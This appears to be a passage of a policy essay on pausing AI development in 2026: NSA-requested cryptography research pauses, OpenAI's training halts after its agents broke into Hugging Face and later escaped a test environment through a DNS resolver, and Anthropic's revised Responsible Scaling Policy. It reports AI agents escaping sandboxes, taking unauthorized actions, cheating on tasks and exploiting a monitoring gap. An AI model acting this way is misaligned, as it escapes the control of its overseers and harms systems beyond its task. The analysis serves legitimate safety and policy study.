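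Governments and companies had already started replacing today's public-key ciphers because a large quantum computer could break them. The replacements, called *post-quantum cryptography*, rely on different mathematics, and the joint statement says the secret findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a June executive order gave American agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. Their timetable is a poor guide for other organizations, such as county hospitals, which have far fewer engineers per server.

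Even fully replacing a cipher doesn't protect messages already sent with it. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A medical record that someone copied in 2026 will be readable once the old cipher is broken, no matter what the hospital installs afterwards.

### How a pause changes the time left for repair

A pause delays the discovery of the next weakness. Whether the delay helps depends on when repair starts and how attackers would learn of the weakness. In an invented example, replacing a cipher takes four years. An AI company finds an attack in one year if it keeps working, or in two if it pauses for a year. A hostile government either steals the method six months after the company finds it or discovers it independently five years from now. The table shows how long systems remain open to attack.

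| Start of repair | How the attacker gets the method | Exposure without a pause | Exposure with a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company finds the attack | Independent discovery | None | 1 year |
| When the company finds the attack | Theft | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Now | Independent discovery | None | None |
| Now | Theft | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

A pause does harm when repairs won't start without a discovery and the attacker doesn't need to steal one. If repairs have already begun and theft is the main danger, the pause gives them a full extra year. In the second row, the pause only delays everything by a year, unless the company uses the time to make theft harder.

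For the older ciphers, the situation in December was closest to the bottom two rows, because replacement was under way and the government had just told everyone to hurry. But VandeHei reports that the companies' progress led the NSA to issue its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. A pause a year earlier might have delayed that warning.

The top two rows are the better guide for the post-quantum standards. Nobody is preparing to replace these standards, and a flaw in them would do far less damage if it were discovered now than after billions of devices had switched. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, since the world is in the middle of choosing new ones. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers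 rely on, which would leave them with nothing to switch to.

### Four different measures

News reports used the word "pause" for several restrictions that have different effects.

*Stopping the research*, the main part of the NSA's reported request, prevents a company from making the discovery. This protects against every kind of leak from that company, but it also deprives defenders of the warning.

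*Restricting who does the research* lets discoveries continue with fewer people able to leak them. The NSA asked for this too, and Geo News reports that it is considering a rule requiring security clearances. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Many of the companies' experts are foreigners, and the government could bar some of them from reading their own work by classifying it. A smaller team also has fewer people to notice mistakes.

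The NSA is considering requiring that it see significant findings first. It protects American networks, but it also breaks foreign codes, so it would sometimes gain by keeping a weakness secret. Soghoian thinks the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. There is no public evidence that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. A rule letting the NSA see findings first would still be safer if it set a deadline for warning defenders and had someone outside the intelligence agencies make the decisions.

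*Delaying publication* lets researchers keep working but withholds the method while others prepare. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports this in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She wants careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. She argues that people come to trust ciphers that survive determined attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in public confidence, but cryptographers have long made the same argument.

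Secrecy also harms defenders. In its December 3 statement, NIST told organizations to speed up their plans but named no affected algorithm. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that takes important systems offline. The authorities could reduce the guesswork by naming the affected ciphers while keeping the method secret. Naming them would still show rivals where to look, and the joint statement also withholds the exact dates of discovery. But the NSA's guidance already singles out certain ciphers for removal, and experts drew their conclusions from it within two days, which means much of the hint is already public.

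*Blocking models from giving help* keeps customers from repeating the discovery with a commercial model. It doesn't prevent theft from the developer or stop people who run their own models. It also burdens outside cryptographers, who would need some form of vetted access to keep testing ciphers.

In the joint statement, the two companies commit to delaying publication, blocking help, and restricting access to what they have already found. Goldwasser's argument is compatible with these commitments, but she disagrees with stopping the research.

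### The case for stopping anyway

A company that withdraws a dangerous model can at least switch off the copies it controls. But a mathematical method for breaking a cipher may fit into a few pages, and anyone who has read it can use it or pass it on. No later order can recall the method, and the world would need years to replace the cipher. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work. The companies oversee their own security, and OpenAI's security had failed to contain its own agents in July.

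Stopping research also disrupts less than stopping a product, because no hospital or military unit relies on attacks that researchers have yet to find. People who would halt a dangerous system even when others depend on it therefore have an easier case to make here than in the recall of Fable 5. If a stolen method could expose bank transfers, medical records and military messages at once, a delay of a few weeks to secure the findings and plan the warning is a small harm by comparison. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

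That is a good argument for a short pause with a task to complete, but it gets weaker the longer the pause lasts. One of Reuters' sources put the time lost at Anthropic at nearly two months, and estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind, although a general lead is weak evidence of who is ahead in codebreaking. Soghoian told Reuters there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". If he is right, a pause prevents a smaller share of the harm each month, while defenders continue to go without information about the ciphers they are about to adopt.

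### The virus research pause of 2014

The US government has completed one well-known pause on research whose results could be dangerous. On October 17, 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

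Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told The New York Times in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects. The agency later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, under a policy that allowed exceptions for research urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. MERS research was a clear candidate because the natural virus does not make ordinary mice ill. Researchers had to adapt it to mice before they could test vaccines and drugs on them, which could count as making the virus more harmful.

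The pause lasted three years and two months, until December 19, 2017. Its clearest benefits were a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, which the government commissioned, and the rules the government wrote for reviewing such experiments before funding them. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an outbreak, because an accident would have been unlikely in any three-year period. The harm it did is almost as uncertain. One prominent influenza project, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, received permission to resume only in early 2019, Science reported. But no one has shown that the delay held up a vaccine, and critics of the experiments doubted that they had ever done much to prepare for a pandemic.

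The comparison with cryptography fails on the most important point, which is whether the danger exists before the research does. An enhanced virus does not exist until somebody makes it or it evolves naturally, so stopping the experiment removes one source of the danger. The weaknesses in today's ciphers "have always existed", in the words of the joint statement, and someone else can still find them. A virus can also infect a laboratory worker by accident, while a mathematical result harms nobody until a person or an AI agent uses it. Guarding the results can therefore remove more of the risk in cryptography than in virology.

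The government also had more control in 2014. It paid for the experiments, which needed specialized laboratories, and could stop them by withholding money. AI companies pay for their own research. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would be binding or who would enforce them. In the 1990s, the American government tried and failed to control the spread of strong encryption.

The exemptions are the part of the 2014 pause most worth copying. Officials published the pause's scope and a ground for exceptions, and they let researchers continue work that vaccines and drugs depended on. From its first day, a pause on AI research on cryptography should likewise exempt testing of the post-quantum standards. Neither the NSA nor the companies have said publicly whether that testing has continued.

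## OpenAI's two-week training pause

OpenAI has disclosed more about an earlier halt than about its cryptography research. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had never before paused any of its development over safety.

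### What stopped and what kept running

The pause mainly affected *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to score better. Many tasks require the model to run code or use other tools, so it can do harm long before its release.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case what else could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was narrower, covering its latest models intended for release.

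On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July attack. "Critical" is the highest risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy dating from 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

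Further tests settled the question by September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser, ran commands on the host computer, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet-capable tools | Right after the July intrusion | Case by case, under new controls |
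| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Late July | About two weeks later |
| The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | By August 18 | August 28 |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | August 7 | Case by case, once it complied |
| Some smaller experimental runs | By September 1 | Still on hold on September 1 |

Customers noticed little, because OpenAI kept its products running and continued to work on them. It also kept doing smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to check its new safeguards before risking the large run. As it moved research into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment work. The disruption outlasted the two-week pause. On August 18, after the pause had ended, OpenAI's safety lead Mia Glaese said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", as quoted in The Next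 Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Why a training run is cheap to halt

Developers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's parameters and the other values the training software needs to continue. If they stop a run, they lose only the computation since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, they lose at most an hour of work, even if the run has already lasted three months.

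Nobody outside OpenAI depends on an unfinished model, so the company could stop training Astra without asking a hospital or a military unit to find a substitute.

A halt also works well against accidents during training. OpenAI's agents cannot escape from a paused training run, and no rival can take their place. The halt therefore prevents nearly all of that harm for as long as it lasts.

A model that has learned to cheat on its tasks will still cheat when training resumes from a checkpoint, so its developer may have to return to an earlier one and throw away weeks of work. A thief can also steal a checkpoint while training is paused. OpenAI began encrypting Astra's checkpoints and restricting access to them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

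### What the pause cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI had used to investigate the attack, a separate expense, cost an estimated $4 million to $15 million.

The size of the training run OpenAI held back is not public, but Astra's own run used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that do most of the computation, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, leaving that many chips idle for two weeks would cost roughly $100 million, and a month would cost a little over twice as much. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI could use the idle chips for other work, such as serving customers or running smaller experiments.

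The safeguards that OpenAI added during the pause may eventually cost more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If that activity cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, monitoring would add about $200 million a year.

Safety research needs the same machines, and often the same tool-using models, as the work a halt is meant to stop. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the halt had interrupted some of it. Researchers may need to run a model again to learn why it tried to escape, and a complete halt would leave them with only old logs.

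Defenders also had to wait for Astra, though OpenAI has not said how long it delayed the release. During testing, the model found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. Stopping the tests would also stop such discoveries. But even without the delay, defenders could not have used Astra's full abilities. At launch it refused to write exploit demonstrations for most users, and OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

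Continuing to train would also have had drawbacks. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have followed without a pause.

Whether the pause was worth these costs depends on what OpenAI did with the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $10 billion accident has a 3% chance if training continues, and a 1% chance if the company first repairs its test environments. Pausing for repairs prevents $200 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the company repairs nothing, the pause only delays the risk, which is still 3% when training resumes.

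### Whether OpenAI lost ground

OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after it restarted the large run. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the same week. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI's pace of releases had fallen behind its rivals', but a pause of a few weeks can explain only part of that.

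OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, included results for rival models. The two middle columns below show the models OpenAI and Anthropic had on the market before the pause, and the last two show their successors.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 60.9 | 62.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
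| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | – | 63.8% | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 87.8% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 44.5% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| ExploitGym (turning known flaws into attacks) | 30.3% | 28.4% | 42.4% | 30.4% |

OpenAI fell further behind on the combined index, from 1.2 points to 4.5, but overtook Anthropic in mathematics and command-line work and extended its lead in hacking. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, so the selection may favor it, although it included two tests that it lost. The results don't show a collapse in its position.

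The model released on September 3 may also be too early a test of the pause's effect. The large run that OpenAI held back was for later versions of Astra, and it restarted only on August 28, so it could have contributed little, if anything, to that model. Any delay or loss of quality would show up in later models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have arrived sooner or been better without the pause.

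Anthropic also paused training. In mid-August, it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its agents took unauthorized actions. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, judging by the dates in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). They had not announced any agreement, but each lost less ground than it would have if the other had kept training at full speed.

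The episode is therefore good evidence that a leading developer can stop its riskiest training for a few weeks, restart it and still release a competitive model. It offers little evidence about a six-month halt, or one during which every rival continues. Customers rarely change suppliers over a two-week delay, but they may after missing two generations of models.

### The escape in September

On September 20, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment. The agent was working on an information-search task and was not supposed to have internet access. However, it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the security improvements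 OpenAI had announced in August were insufficient.

This escape was much smaller than the July attack, but it showed that at least one route out of OpenAI's test environments was still open after the first pause. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having testers attack the system further.

OpenAI used teams of AI agents for those tests and told them to try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents also discovered that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the error in February without realizing it was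 a security problem, and they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. The work done during this halt helped defenders well beyond OpenAI.

OpenAI's products also continued during this pause. On September 29, two days before training resumed, the company published safety information about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

The case for halting a dangerous system regardless of what depends on it is strong here, because so little depended on the training. OpenAI had tested its defenses during the first pause, but evidently not well enough. If it had kept the large run on hold until its agents had repeatedly failed to break out, it would have paid for more idle hardware and accepted a further delay, but it might have found the gap before September 20.

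### Late, partial and already promised

The complaint that OpenAI acted late is hard to dispute, because the company resumed its evaluations in July without understanding the warning signs from May. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the attack that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so nobody was monitoring it.

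Critics also point out that OpenAI kept smaller experiments running, along with any Astra work that met the new security rules. Axios remarked that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. A partial halt can still be the right choice, because a run with no tools and no network connection has little chance of attacking anyone. OpenAI's initial halt singled out code execution and internet access, the abilities that had made the July attack possible. But a partial halt depends on the company correctly judging which runs are dangerous, and OpenAI had misjudged that in July.

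The most specific criticism is that OpenAI had already promised, in its Preparedness Framework, to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. On July 25, before OpenAI disclosed any pause, several experts argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached that level. They included Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, both quoted in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Johnson acknowledged that this was open to dispute, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have included the most severe kind.

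OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the classification but said it was reviewing the incident. It later wrote that Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical", and that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was slowing Astra's development as the framework required. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the pause as the company keeping its word, saying "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety.

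The framework's wording helps OpenAI. It required a halt only until the company had *specified* adequate standards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day it announced the Astra finding. On a literal reading, the obligation could have ended almost immediately. A promise that a company can satisfy by writing a new document gives the public little protection. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, and in July it dissolved the team responsible for it.

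Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's account is weakest on verification. It disclosed the two-week pause only after it ended, although staff had said publicly on August 5 that they were slowing research to improve security. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had found several holes in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every hole that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

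## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause alone

Anthropic paused training in the summer of 2026, about six months after withdrawing a promise to stop in certain circumstances regardless of what its rivals did. It said it withdrew the promise because the world may become less safe if one careful developer stops while the others continue, a reason that applies to any unilateral halt.

### What the promise said

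In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the company as "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

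The promise always had an exception, which later became broader. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, found that the 2023 policy allowed looser rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version set a much lower bar. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, Anthropic would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

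Version 2.2 also contained a graduated response for cases where Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once. The company would begin with interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one. It would delete the model's parameters if it could not protect them from theft, and pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was strong enough.

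### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military use. The timing seems to be a coincidence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had led the rewriting and pushed for the change for about a year.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards, publish safety goals and grade its progress on them, and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. The harder requirements, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the most capable models, are now industry recommendations that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

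An appendix lists what the company will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
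| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, sets a demanding standard for "highly capable" models. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. A model that was dangerous only because of its hacking skills would not qualify.

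Between February and July, Anthropic revised the text around the conditions in the appendix but left the conditions themselves unchanged. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that was appropriate. Version 3.4 goes slightly further, stating that even outside the listed situations, the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

The appendix still does not cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic said it was preparing for that case, but the policy requires no delay in it. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and explain what the company did to encourage regulation.

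### The argument, premise by premise

In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that the total risk rises when a careful developer pauses, because its rivals continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events.

Some rivals would probably continue if one company paused. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Google and Meta evidently kept working through the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, since both announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI released Astra. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly all paused their cryptography research when the NSA asked them to, so rivals that ignore one company's halt may still stop together at a government's request.

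Karnofsky also doubted that any frontier company would pause significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Less than six months later, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, citing its own safety framework. That pause may not count as significant, but OpenAI evidently did not think a short pause would ruin it.

The claim that the least careful developer sets the pace is weaker. If the leader stops, the lead passes to a runner-up that has been slower so far. A front-runner also speeds up its rivals by showing them what is possible, attracting investors to the whole field, and producing answers they can train their own models on. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that many people once understood Anthropic to have said it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and notes that its models now define that frontier. If Anthropic's progress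 speeds up its rivals, a halt would slow them somewhat.

The claim also assumes that the developer that stops is more careful than those that continue. That may be true of Anthropic, but agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions in 2026, so outsiders cannot assume a large difference between the two.

The longer a company halts training, the more safety research it loses. OpenAI lost little in a two-week halt. After two years without training, researchers would be studying obsolete models, and their employer might no longer be able to pay them.

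Pausing alone could increase or reduce a company's influence. Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw, because an offer carries more weight from someone with a good chance of winning. A company that stops for years gives up that position. But his point also supports making the offer early, while the company still has a lead.

A unilateral pause raises total risk only if the danger from the rival that takes the developer's place outweighs the danger the pause removes plus the benefit of any slowdown it causes. Anthropic estimates none of these in its policy. It is appropriately cautious in claiming only that a unilateral pause "could result" in a less safe world. That possibility justifies not promising to pause in every case, but it does not justify assuming that a pause would fail.

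### When a promise to stop distorts the tests

Karnofsky's strongest argument for dropping the promise, which has little to do with rivals, is that an automatic halt gave everyone involved a reason to want reassuring results. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic into a pause that might last years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were good enough, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

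Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can't show that a model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral slowdown in this zone would probably backfire, because most people would see it as a false alarm.

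The threat of a halt also puts useful pressure on a company. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for weapons work, because meeting a public goal required many departments to cooperate. He expects embarrassment over missed goals to keep providing much of that pressure. Mowshowitz doubts it and fears that a company that never has to stop will invest too little in precautions.

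Chris Painter works at METR, which helped Karnofsky develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In comments to TIME that Mowshowitz quotes, Painter welcomed the public risk reports and safety goals but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds provided such a moment, even if Anthropic had placed them badly.

### What a broken promise costs

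The old policy had always allowed revisions, so Anthropic could say it had never promised to keep the pause rule forever, but many people had understood the rule as a firmer commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Karnofsky published his explanation, wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to a mast. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called the conditions "very clear". Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were and made no claim about whether they could change.

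In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one person wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that such claims probably had some truth to them but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgment.

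Even some severe critics did not want Anthropic to honor the promise. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but also thought the company should be held accountable for having made the promise. Williams and Freund began with a negative view and ended with a more positive one. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exit, or dropped it openly. Williams and Freund preferred the last option, partly because the exit would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small.

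The loss of trust matters most for Anthropic's remaining promises. Its pledge to match careful competitors affects them only if they believe it, and they have just watched Anthropic withdraw another pledge when it became inconvenient. Mowshowitz argues that the reversal made it harder for developers to coordinate with each other and with governments in the future. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones.

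Trust is also a problem because Anthropic sets its own safety goals, grades its own progress, decides what to redact from its reports, and estimates how its protections compare with its rivals'. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information, although since April the Trust can also request a review. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that Anthropic's leaders, including Karnofsky through his marriage, stand to become very rich if the company keeps growing. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to want someone else to make the estimates.

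### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the worry about rivals mathematically. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

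A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The rival therefore overtakes if

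s > Δ / e

and the leader can win only by keeping its safety at or below Δ / e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is at most 0.4, so the chance of disaster is at least 60%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would lower that chance to 20%.

The paper's general results support the same conclusion. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Surprisingly, the danger also increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. With two teams, safety is lowest when they can see that they are almost equally capable.

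In the model, a leader that insists on more safety than Δ / e loses the race. This seems to support Anthropic, but losing can also make everyone safer. If the leader insisted on safety of 0.9, the rival would only have to drop to just under 0.7 to overtake, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to about 30%. The leader would still rather win with safety of 0.4, for a payoff of 0.4, than lose this way, for a payoff of about 0.35. If it left the race altogether, its one rival would have nobody to beat and would choose full safety, and the leader's payoff would rise to 0.5.

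This happens because the two teams are equally cautious by nature, and only competition makes them cut safety. Anthropic assumes instead that some rivals would stay careless even if it stopped. Almost nothing else in the dispute matters as much as which assumption is closer to the truth. With several teams, the others would also keep racing one another after the leader left, so the gain would be smaller than in a race between two.

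### An invented example

Suppose a careful developer and one rival are competing to build the next generation of models. The careful developer has a 60% chance of getting there first. If it does, the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If the rival does, the risk is 15%. The total risk is then

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%

If the careful developer stops and the rival continues, the risk rises to 15%, so the share averted is minus two-thirds. If the rival responds by stopping too, the risk falls to 2%, which allows for accidents with existing models and for developers who join later.

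Let q be the chance that the rival follows. Stopping leaves a risk of 15% − 13% × q, which is below 9% only if q is greater than 6/13, or about 46%. In general, the chance has to exceed

L × (R − r) / (R − j)

where L is the careful developer's chance of leading, r is the risk if it leads, R is the risk if the rival leads, and j is the risk if both stop. The table changes one assumption at a time.

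| Assumption | Risk if the careful developer continues | Risk if it stops alone | Chance of the rival following must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9% | 15% | 46% |
| The careful developer has a 90% chance of leading | 6% | 15% | 69% |
| The careful developer's own risk is 12% | 13.2% | 15% | 14% |
| A joint halt still leaves a 10% risk | 9% | 15% | No chance is high enough |
| Once alone, the rival cuts more corners and its risk is 20% | 9% | 20% | 61% |
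| Once alone, the rival takes more care and its risk is 10% | 9% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Once alone, the rival takes more care and its risk is 8% | 9% | 8% | No chance needed |

The answer depends most on how careful the developer really is and how its rival behaves after the developer pauses. If a company believes its own risk is 5% when it is really 12%, it will pause only if it sees at least a 46% chance that the rival will follow, when a 14% chance would be enough. Companies have strong incentives to underestimate their own risk. If both developers think they are the careful one, each can use this calculation to justify continuing, and neither pauses.

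The chance that the rival follows can also change. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and could have prompted others to act. Karnofsky expects that a pause would have made the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the politics of early 2026 and helped its competitors raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right later, given better evidence and a different political climate. But Anthropic can help create that climate, and Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames its choices on a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

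The example also assumes that a developer who stops has left the race for good, but most real pauses are short. Suppose the careful developer pauses for a few weeks and uses the time to reduce its own risk from 5% to 3%, while its chance of leading falls from 60% to 55%. The total risk drops to 8.4% even if the rival never pauses, and the pause is worthwhile as long as the developer keeps more than a 50% chance of leading. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against a long halt than against a short pause to fix a problem.

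### Stopping whatever the others do

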